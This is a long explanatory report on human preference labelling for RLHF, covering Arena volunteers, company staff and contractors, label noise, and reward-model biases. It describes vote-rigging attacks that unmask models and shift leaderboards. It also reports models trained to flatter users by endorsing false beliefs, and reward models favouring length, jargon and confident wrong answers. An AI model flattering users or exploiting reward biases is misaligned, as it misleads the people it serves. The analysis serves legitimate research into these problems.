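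Visitors to Arena can ask whatever they like. Chiang and colleagues found 600 topic clusters among the prompts, including poetry, database queries and travel plans, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. Arena's prompts averaged 95 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 19 in Anthropic's 2022 data. However, 77% of the conversations were in English, and Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers. Visitors must also agree to let Arena publish their conversations, which presumably discourages them from bringing confidential work.

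An organiser can change this mix by recruiting elsewhere. The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, which had collected more than 250,000 unpaid votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that 89% of the site's prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% in one large set of conversations from the team behind Arena. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, which may explain why science and education account for about 32% of prompts. Pupils who vote as a class exercise are unpaid but not quite volunteers. A national digital skills programme expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026.

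To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, and had two experts judge the same answers without seeing the models' names. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, where several of Arena's creators worked. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

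| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts 1 and 2 | 89.4%, 86.9% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

In the second set of battles, visitors agreed with one expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. Where visitors did worse, Chiang and colleagues mostly blame factual errors that the visitors missed. The win rates fit that explanation, since someone who misses errors will favour the stronger model less often. But the experts also had a search engine and instructions to use it, so the study can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of the extra checking.

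Arena's voters have also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs of models that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The trend persisted within votes from the same network address, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share stayed flat among votes that picked a winner. A developer can therefore combine comparisons from different months more safely than ratings of whether an answer was acceptable. Like OpenAssistant, Arena relies heavily on its keenest users. The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of these votes.

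### Arena votes as training data

Arena collects votes to rank models, but the votes are also preference data. Its organisers released 33,000 conversations with votes from April to June 2023, which *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) used to train and test models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) included both that release and a later one of about 55,000 votes in its study of preference training, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on Arena votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) fitted a model of users' preferences to about 115,000 released battles. NVIDIA, a commercial developer, also used Arena votes in training Nemotron 3 Super.

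Arena votes have some drawbacks for training. They compare answers from dozens of developers' models, so few are on-policy for any one developer. Arena has released only some of its votes, and some developers have had access to more than others. Licences can also limit training. The French government publishes compar:IA's data under an open licence, but restricts answers from proprietary and some open-weight models to analysis and evaluation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts 137,293 French-language votes for a winner in the July 2026 release, and a developer who respects those restrictions can train on only some of them.

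### Careless and coordinated voting

Visitors to an arena aren't paid, so the organisers can't withhold pay from those who vote without reading the answers. *RSI Arena* (October 2026) reported on a small arena that ran for four days at an AI research conference and online. The organisers excluded their own votes, votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, and other noisy votes. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 (77%) passed these filters. Yet voters passed 100 of the 102 attention checks, in which one of the answers was off-topic. Such checks catch people who click at random, but someone who skims both answers can pass them easily.

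Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of the votes in a 55,000-vote Arena data set with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved five places on the leaderboard. They assumed the 10% figure because they had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

Random votes do less harm to a reward model than to a leaderboard. If 73% of attentive voters prefer response A and a tenth of all votes are random, A's share falls to 70.7%. The gap between the two responses' scores falls from 0.99 to 0.88, but A still scores higher. Leaderboard positions are more fragile because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4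 had lost to a much weaker model.

Filtering out careless voters is difficult because careful ones also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organisation. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes below zero. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would have removed some of these students' judgements too.

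Coordinated votes push in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could tell which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy, which defeats Arena's anonymity. In simulations, about 700 votes lifted the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 did the same for the fifth-placed one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. Arena's organisers said at the time that they knew of no real attempts. They already used bot detection and vote limits, and were adding more checks, including a login.

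These studies measured changes in leaderboards and did not train reward models on the altered votes. A thousand dishonest votes would be 1% of a training set of 100,000, so their effect on a reward model would probably be small unless they were concentrated on a few kinds of prompt. Defences such as logins and stricter checks may also drive away honest visitors. Termignon and colleagues chose not to require accounts for compar:IA because they wanted people with no technical background to take part.

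### Researchers and other employees as labellers

The smallest internal labeller pool is the research team itself, which OpenAI used at the start of its summarisation project. Researchers know exactly what they are looking for, but they have little time to label and may want a particular model to win.

Databricks, a data and AI company, involved far more of its staff in 2023. By its own account, more than 5,000 employees, encouraged by a contest, wrote about 15,000 prompts and responses in March and April to train its Dolly model. The company wanted data that it and others could use commercially, without relying on ChatGPT's output. The employees wrote demonstrations for a model to imitate and did not rank alternatives, so this wasn't preference data. Because the data was open, others could use it too, and Kilcher and colleagues included 14,250 of the Dolly examples in the training mix for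 one of their models.

In February 2023, CNBC reported that Google had asked employees to spend two to four hours testing its unreleased Bard chatbot and to rewrite poor answers on subjects they knew well. Google's instructions called for a polite, neutral tone and told staff not to describe Bard as a person. It isn't clear whether Google turned the corrections into comparisons, as Anthropic did with its contractors' rewrites. Employees could start at once and knew many subjects, but the instructions meant they were also enforcing a house style.

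xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, hired people specifically for this kind of work and called them AI tutors. StartupTalky's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Amid Grok AI Training Cutbacks* put their typical pay at $35 to $65 an hour, roughly two to four times the median in the 2025 survey of American data workers. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. The Week (2025) reported that some employees had first had to take a series of tests. xAI's email to those it dismissed, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees* (2025) quoted, said that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The company announced that it would expand its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance tenfold.

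That expansion may not have gone as planned. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported on 3 June 2026 that xAI had paused hiring for the specialist team. Five days later, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting tutors for Chinese. The reports could both be true if the pause had exceptions. The reorganisation shows that xAI expected specialists to be worth more than generalists. However, these reports include no comparison of Grok before and after the reorganisation, and no information on how much of the tutors' work was ranking responses.

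By August 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX, and Elon Musk told SpaceX's staff that Grok would train on internal company data, including their communications. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* adds that he urged employees in every department to test internal Grok tools and give feedback on them. This feedback is closer to preference data than the communications are, because an engineer who says an answer is wrong is judging a response, while an old email shows only how the engineer writes.

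In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens, and its chief technology officer said they couldn't opt out on company laptops, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). More than 1,800 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta paused it in June, after private conversations and performance data became visible across the company. Although the recordings contained no rankings, the episode shows that data kept inside a company can still be exposed to colleagues.

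### Comparing volunteers, staff and contractors

| | Volunteers | Staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Interest, free access to models, points | Salary, contests, requests from management | Hourly pay or pay per task |
| Knowledge of the goal | Written guidelines at OpenAssistant, almost none on Arena | Very good among researchers, variable among others | Depends on training and contact with researchers |
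| Cost | No wages, but organisers pay for computing and moderation | $35–65 an hour for xAI's tutors; for others, time away from their usual work | A median of $15 an hour in the 2025 US survey of data workers, much more for professionals |
| Speed | 1,000–2,000 votes a day on Arena around the start of 2024 | Quick to start, but few spare hours | Slow to train, then grows with the budget |
| Confidentiality | Low, since projects often publish the data | Highest, if access within the company is limited | Depends on contracts and the vendor |
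| Range of prompts | Wide, but visitors decide | Likely to reflect the company's work | The developer can specify it |
| Independence from the developer | Highest, though outsiders can try to influence the result | Lowest | Limited, since the developer sets the instructions and pays |

The wages, voting rates and languages in these entries are on record, but nobody in the projects above measured whether employees favour their own company's model, or whether volunteers read more carefully than people whose pay depends on speed. Both effects are reasonable guesses. Hiding the models' names would reduce the first but might not remove it, because staff may recognise the style they have been told to prefer.

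Confidentiality doesn't always rule out volunteers, since developers do test unreleased models on them. When Zhao and colleagues sampled Arena's answers in October 2024, about 20% came from two versions of a model that was two days from release. The models' names were hidden, but anyone could read the answers. A developer that has a secret product plan, or whose prompts contain customers' data, would still need staff or contractors under a confidentiality agreement.

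The most important trade-off is probably between understanding the developer's goal and being independent of the developer. A developer's own staff can precisely apply a particular rule, such as when to refuse a request, and say where it is unclear. But if the developer wants to know which answers people outside the company like, staff who know the company's idea of a good answer may reproduce it. Volunteers can answer that question better, provided that those who volunteer resemble the people the developer wants to serve.

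None of these projects gave the same comparisons to volunteers, employees and contractors. Arena's relabelling came closest, but its experts also worked under different conditions. OpenAI's check on its InstructGPT labellers only compared contractors with other contractors. To isolate the effect of the labeller pool, a developer would need to give every group the same comparisons, instructions, tools and time, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. Without such an experiment, a difference between OpenAssistant's models and InstructGPT could come from the volunteers, the human-written replies, the starting models or the training.

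## How accurate are the rankings, and how much do errors harm the reward model?

Contractors, volunteers and staff all make some choices they would reverse on a second look. Developers rarely have an answer key for counting these mistakes, so they usually report the agreement rate, which is how often two people choose the same response in the same comparison. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 50% agreement is no evidence of skill.

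### Agreement rates

Two early OpenAI projects provide baseline rates of agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

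Labellers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the difference could easily be chance, because the two summarisation figures have standard errors of 2 and 4 points. The difficulty of the comparison mattered more. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on two highly random samples from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from the starting model and the other from a person. When they discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Since agreement depends so much on the responses, a rate from 2022 is a poor guide to how often people would agree about two good answers from a current model.

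The rate at which labellers agree can also be lower or higher than the rate at which they are right. Suppose there is a right answer and two labellers each find it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time. But if both labellers favour the longer answer because of its length, or both miss the same factual error, they can agree on the wrong ranking. Some comparisons have no right answer, because the labellers want different things from a response.

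Labelling errors also limit how well a reward model can appear to do. Developers test the model on labels it wasn't trained on, so if 84% of those labels are right, a perfect model scores 84%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers who supplied their training data, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other.

### What random errors do

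Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer response A to response B, and labellers record the wrong choice 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the responses. A then receives 74% of the recorded votes (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) instead of 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this reduces the gap between the two responses' scores from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

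| True share preferring A | True gap | Share after 20% errors | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Large gaps shrink the most. At this error rate, no response can win more than 80% of the votes, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The reward model can still learn which response is better, but it understates the difference between a slight improvement and a dramatic one. Errors also make the order harder to detect. When two responses are nearly equal, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to be equally sure which one people prefer.

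Smaller gaps between scores weaken the reinforcement learning that follows. How far the language model moves depends on the score divided by β, the strength of the drift penalty, so multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A developer can lower β to compensate, but a single value of β can't correct compression that is stronger for some pairs than for others. A better remedy is to build an estimated error rate into the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did.

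For *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons in four public data sets. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The paper therefore understates the harm when it describes performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong. Keeping 79% is worse than it sounds, because random guessing scores 50%. At that level, a reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55%.

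The reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the researchers swapped more labels, as the arithmetic above implies. On one data set, the predictions also became better calibrated. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the reward model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

Labellers' mistakes probably harm the reward model less than randomly swapping the same proportion of rankings would. People disagree most about close comparisons, where choosing the slightly worse response does little harm. Mistakes are more harmful when two responses seem close in quality only because the labellers have missed a serious error in one of them.

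### More labels or more comparisons?

Taking the majority vote of several labellers on the same comparison removes some of the random error. If three labellers are each right 72% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 80.9% of the time. When OpenAI's summarisation team combined three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, a little over half of the predicted gain.

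One likely reason is that labellers find the same comparisons hard. Suppose each labeller is right 89% of the time on one half of the comparisons and 55% of the time on the other half. The average is still 72%, but the majority of three is now right only 77.1% of the time, because a majority vote helps little when each labeller is nearly guessing.

The researchers' own errors could also explain the shortfall. The 72% and 77% measure agreement with researchers, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If each researcher was therefore right about 84% of the time, even a perfect majority vote would have matched a researcher only 84% of the time. A single labeller who matched researchers 72% of the time would have been right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such labellers would have been right about 92% of the time, but would have matched a researcher only 78% of the time. This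 calculation is rough because the 73% comes from a different set of comparisons, but its result fits the measured 77% about as well as the first explanation does.

The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right. If labellers find the same comparisons difficult, extra labels improve the data little, but if the noise in the measurement came from the researchers, using three labels improved the data by much more than five points.

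OpenAI's team, which mostly collected one label per comparison, found that each doubling of the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. On that trend, a developer who labels 20,000 comparisons three times instead of 60,000 comparisons once loses about 1.7 points, so the repeated labelling helps only if the cleaner labels raise accuracy by more than that. The team did not report a direct test of the two options. The gain from extra comparisons varies with the data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that doubling a safety data set raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, and that the larger reward models gained less from extra data than the smaller ones.

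For training, collecting new comparisons is usually better than labelling the same ones again. The reward model averages over similar comparisons, so correct labels on other prompts can offset a mistake on one, and each new comparison also adds coverage. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, which is small, so every wrong label distorts the result. They also show how much people disagree about a response.

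### Errors that all labellers share

Repeated labels don't correct a bias that all the labellers share. Suppose careful judges would prefer a short answer to a long one by 60% to 40%, but every labeller scores the long answer one point higher just for its length. A single label then favours the long answer 64% of the time. The majority of three labels favours it 71% of the time, and this figure keeps rising as the developer buys more labels.

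Once a reward model has learned such a bias, over-optimisation amplifies it in the trained model, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. But it can be hard to say what counts as a bias, because a longer summary often does contain more of what matters, and a list is often easier to use than a paragraph. A preference for length or lists is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the benefit they bring.

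### Length and formatting

OpenAI's summarisation project found some bias towards longer summaries in people and much more in the reward model. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people compared the versions. This group preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. The larger of the two main reward models preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time overall, and 62.6% for shortening edits.

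The models trained with this feedback learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation. After the researchers controlled for length, labellers still preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, down roughly 5 percentage points.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared several biases in the labels and in the reward models trained on them. They took 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a mix of human and machine-made labels that many open reward models use. When only one response used a list or similar structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

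To isolate each feature, the researchers then had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and scored the same pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork data. For structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about 15% of the time, because people chose lists nearly as often as the models did. For jargon and for vague, general claims, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

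Formatting and jargon therefore seem to be different problems, because the preference for lists comes largely from the labellers, whereas the reward models turned a slight preference for jargon into a strong one. The test may explain part of this, as jargon stands out more when two answers differ in nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train language models against these rewards, but they cite an earlier study which found that alignment training easily amplifies a preference for lists and emojis.

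They also tried to correct these biases. For comparisons in which neither response had a given bias, they had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, then trained the reward model further on the new pairs. This taught the reward model not to favour a bad answer for its added jargon, for example. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, and disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement over structure and flattery rose by about 4 or 5 points, because the reward models had not been favouring those features more than people did and the correction went too far.

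By 2026 some developers had also overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model chose between a wrong solution and a correct one, first with the correct solution at about 170 words and then with the same solution padded to about 480. An unbiased model would pick the correct solution equally often both times. An older model from OpenAssistant did no better than chance when the correct solution was unpadded, but often picked it once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, rejected correct solutions because they were long.

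### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score expressions of doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. But all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

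These tests measure only the finished reward model, so they don't show how much of its bias came from labellers. Instructions to labellers may also bias labels in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's request for humility apparently did with InstructGPT.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction inside the reward model. They average the network's internal state over many hedged answers and subtract the average for the plain versions. The difference is a direction in the network's internal space that tracks hedging, and they remove the component along that direction before the network computes a score. Afterwards, each reward model tended to prefer plain answers on questions it would have got right and hedged answers on questions it would have got wrong, as a developer would want. The same method reduced length bias without lowering general accuracy. It did not work well for flattery, which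 does not seem to correspond to any single direction.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers have traced sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, further than any of the other biases. Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed preference labels and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, however, people chose the more flattering version only about half of the time, while chatbots acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The two results are compatible if labellers are not swayed by effusive praise but still favour an answer that takes the user's side.

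*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a tilt in the labels changes the trained model. It starts from the result behind DPO, that ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β). Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and endorsing it scores 0.5 points more than correcting it. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72, so the model ends up agreeing 40% of the time. With β at 0.25, it agrees 65% of the time. At that lower β, a model that started at 1% would rise to just 7%, so the tilt has much less effect on a model that already corrects the belief almost every time.

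Scores vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(score/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When training pressure is weak, comparing the average scores is enough. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

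They then trace the gap in scores back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can create the gap, and it depends on the average of ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing response. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the vote in 19 such comparisons and 1% in a twentieth. Agreement wins 19 of the 20 comparisons and 52% of all the votes, but the average is slightly below zero, so the reward model favours correction overall. A few falsehoods that labellers reject almost unanimously can therefore offset many narrow majorities for agreement. This holds for an ideal reward model with unlimited data, and a real one would need many labels to distinguish 1% support from 5%.

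Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO also gave in to users more often than its starting model.

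This is good evidence for the link between the reward model and the trained model. The link between the labels and the reward model rests more on theory, because the researchers did not vary the labels. They make the testable prediction that labellers who judge answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's and Meta's did, will produce a more sycophantic model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shifts in the labellers' state may be another source of shared bias, and proposes an audit to detect it.

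Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a response endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to pick the best of several responses. Agreement is hard to detect reliably because a response can endorse a claim by leaving something out, and training would favour any agreement that the detector missed.

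### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a leading open reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every hundred tokens. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its results on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Long answers and confident answers probably both earned extra reward, and once longer answers no longer raised the reward, training made the model more confident instead.

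Developers would probably miss this, because they tend to check a correction on a fixed set of responses. On that set, the corrected reward model ranks responses as well as before and no longer favours longer ones. The harm appears only in the new responses that a language model learns to write when trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or overcorrected it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, none came with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

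They advise optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward and reporting any change in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. The corrections by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues look promising on reward-model tests, but those tests alone do not meet this standard.

### Should developers discard unreliable labels?

OpenAI's summarisation team tried the simpler fix of throwing out the worst labels, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that the labellers had marked as less confident were less useful than the others but still better to keep than to drop. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

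The arithmetic of random error explains why. If labellers err independently, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often that labeller is right. Someone who is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73, and someone who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62, about a third as much. Only someone who is guessing should get no weight. OpenAI had also already dismissed its weakest labellers, so there was less to gain from further filtering.

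*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion, that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. It draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a classic 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. People can also interpret a question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one labeller and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question won't reveal these differences, because each labeller may apply their own interpretation consistently.

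The researchers looked for inconsistency in two data sets in which people rated single items on a scale of up to 100. One labeller saw a chatbot give the same greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for the same help. When the same person rated two similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one data set and 36% in the other.

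The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 an opinion formed on the spot. These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted each one. Ratings are also a stricter test of consistency than comparisons, because a person who gives a response 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the alternative on both days.

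To identify inconsistent labellers, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts in the harm data set by theme. They measured how much each labeller's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise. Removing the inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

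It isn't clear what the 18.6% counts. In the detailed simulation, which drew panels of five people, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of labellers, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two, since 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150, while 17 would be 18.6% of about 91. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A labeller who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones may look more erratic than one who gives every prompt on the theme the same rating.

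The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. OpenAI's team tested whether filtering helped a reward model predict labels it had not seen. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether filtering changed the labels, and they leave open whether it would improve a reward model. A changed label could be a correction or a new mistake. Accuracy on held-out labels can also mislead, because a better reward model will score worse if the test labels share the bias that the filter removes.

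To check whether labellers are consistent, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each labeller's items repeats of earlier ones, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would catch people who answer at random, but not people who consistently misread the question. Screening applicants would not replace the repeats, because labellers' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency.

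To find out whether filtering helps, a developer would have to compare language models trained with and without it. One reward model would learn from all the labels, another from only the consistent labellers' labels, and a third from all the labels, weighted by each labeller's consistency. A fourth would learn from a random sample the same size as the filtered set, because otherwise the loss of data could hide the benefit of cleaner labels. The developer would then train a copy of the same language model against each reward model and have new judges compare the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

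If the filtered labels beat the random sample but lost to the full set, the filter would be selecting good labels but discarding too much data, and weighting the labels would be better than filtering them. If the filtered labels also beat the full set, Ghafouri and colleagues' concern would apply to trained models as well as to verdicts. For the disputed harm prompts, the judges would need time to discuss each case and give reasons, as OpenAI's researchers did when their agreement rose to 95%. If the judges still disagreed, the cause would more likely be differing values than careless labelling, and filtering would only exclude some people's values.

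## When do experts or AI models label better than crowd workers?

Extra labels and better filters don't help when nobody in the labeller pool can see the mistake. A crowd worker can tell which of two emails sounds friendlier, but may not notice that a function crashes on an empty list, that a proof divides by zero, that a dose is safe for an adult but not for a child, or that a legal memo relies on a repealed law. Long answers are hard to judge even when they aren't technical, because they contain more claims than most labellers have time to check.

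A labeller who can't check the content will probably choose by the writing. Suppose response A is correct but plain, and response B is fluent but wrong. Everyone who notices the error chooses A, while 70% of those who miss it choose B. If 20% notice, A gets 44% of the vote (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), and the reward model learns to score B 0.24 points higher. If 80% notice, A gets 86% and scores 1.82 points higher. The two responses tie when about 29% notice.

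Some judgements don't need an expert. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models on the same texts. Across three studies, the researchers found no sign that attentive non-experts disagreed with the original expert labels more than with each other. But the labellers were classifying texts, which may depend more on careful reading than on the kind of knowledge needed to find a bug in code.

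Experts also disagree with one another. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, researchers hired specialists at $250 an hour and still struggled to get them to agree. Telling them to focus on major errors and omissions helped. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that some disagreement between experts reflects real differences in judgement, which a majority vote would erase.

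### NVIDIA's HelpSteer data

NVIDIA has published two of the best-documented sets of paid comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used labellers managed by Scale AI. For the original HelpSteer data, NVIDIA had admitted only people who passed a training course and trial assignments. The 2024 project added stricter checks, with three to five people judging each pair independently. Each person rated both responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, chose one of six strengths of preference (or "neither response is valid"), and explained their choice.

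The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and the 22% whose average judgement rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the researchers had removed much of the disagreement, the higher figure is weak evidence of how reliable the labellers were.

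Their best reward model, built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 94.1% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. It ranked first among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. The same Llama model scored 84.0% as a judge without this training. But a model trained on the same comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored only 91.5%. The researchers gained 1.2 points by multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, and the other 1.4 by first training on the helpfulness ratings and adjusting the finished model.

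NVIDIA also recruited specialists for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web but not use language models.

| Part | Comparisons | Extra requirement | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI |
| Science, technology and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Relevant degree | Scale AI |
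| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated |

By then NVIDIA's researchers had stopped using RewardBench, because top scores were close to the maximum and formatting revealed some of the right answers. They instead used RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to hard questions. The reward model that had scored 94.1% on RewardBench scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench.

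| Training data, all with the same 70-billion-parameter base | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
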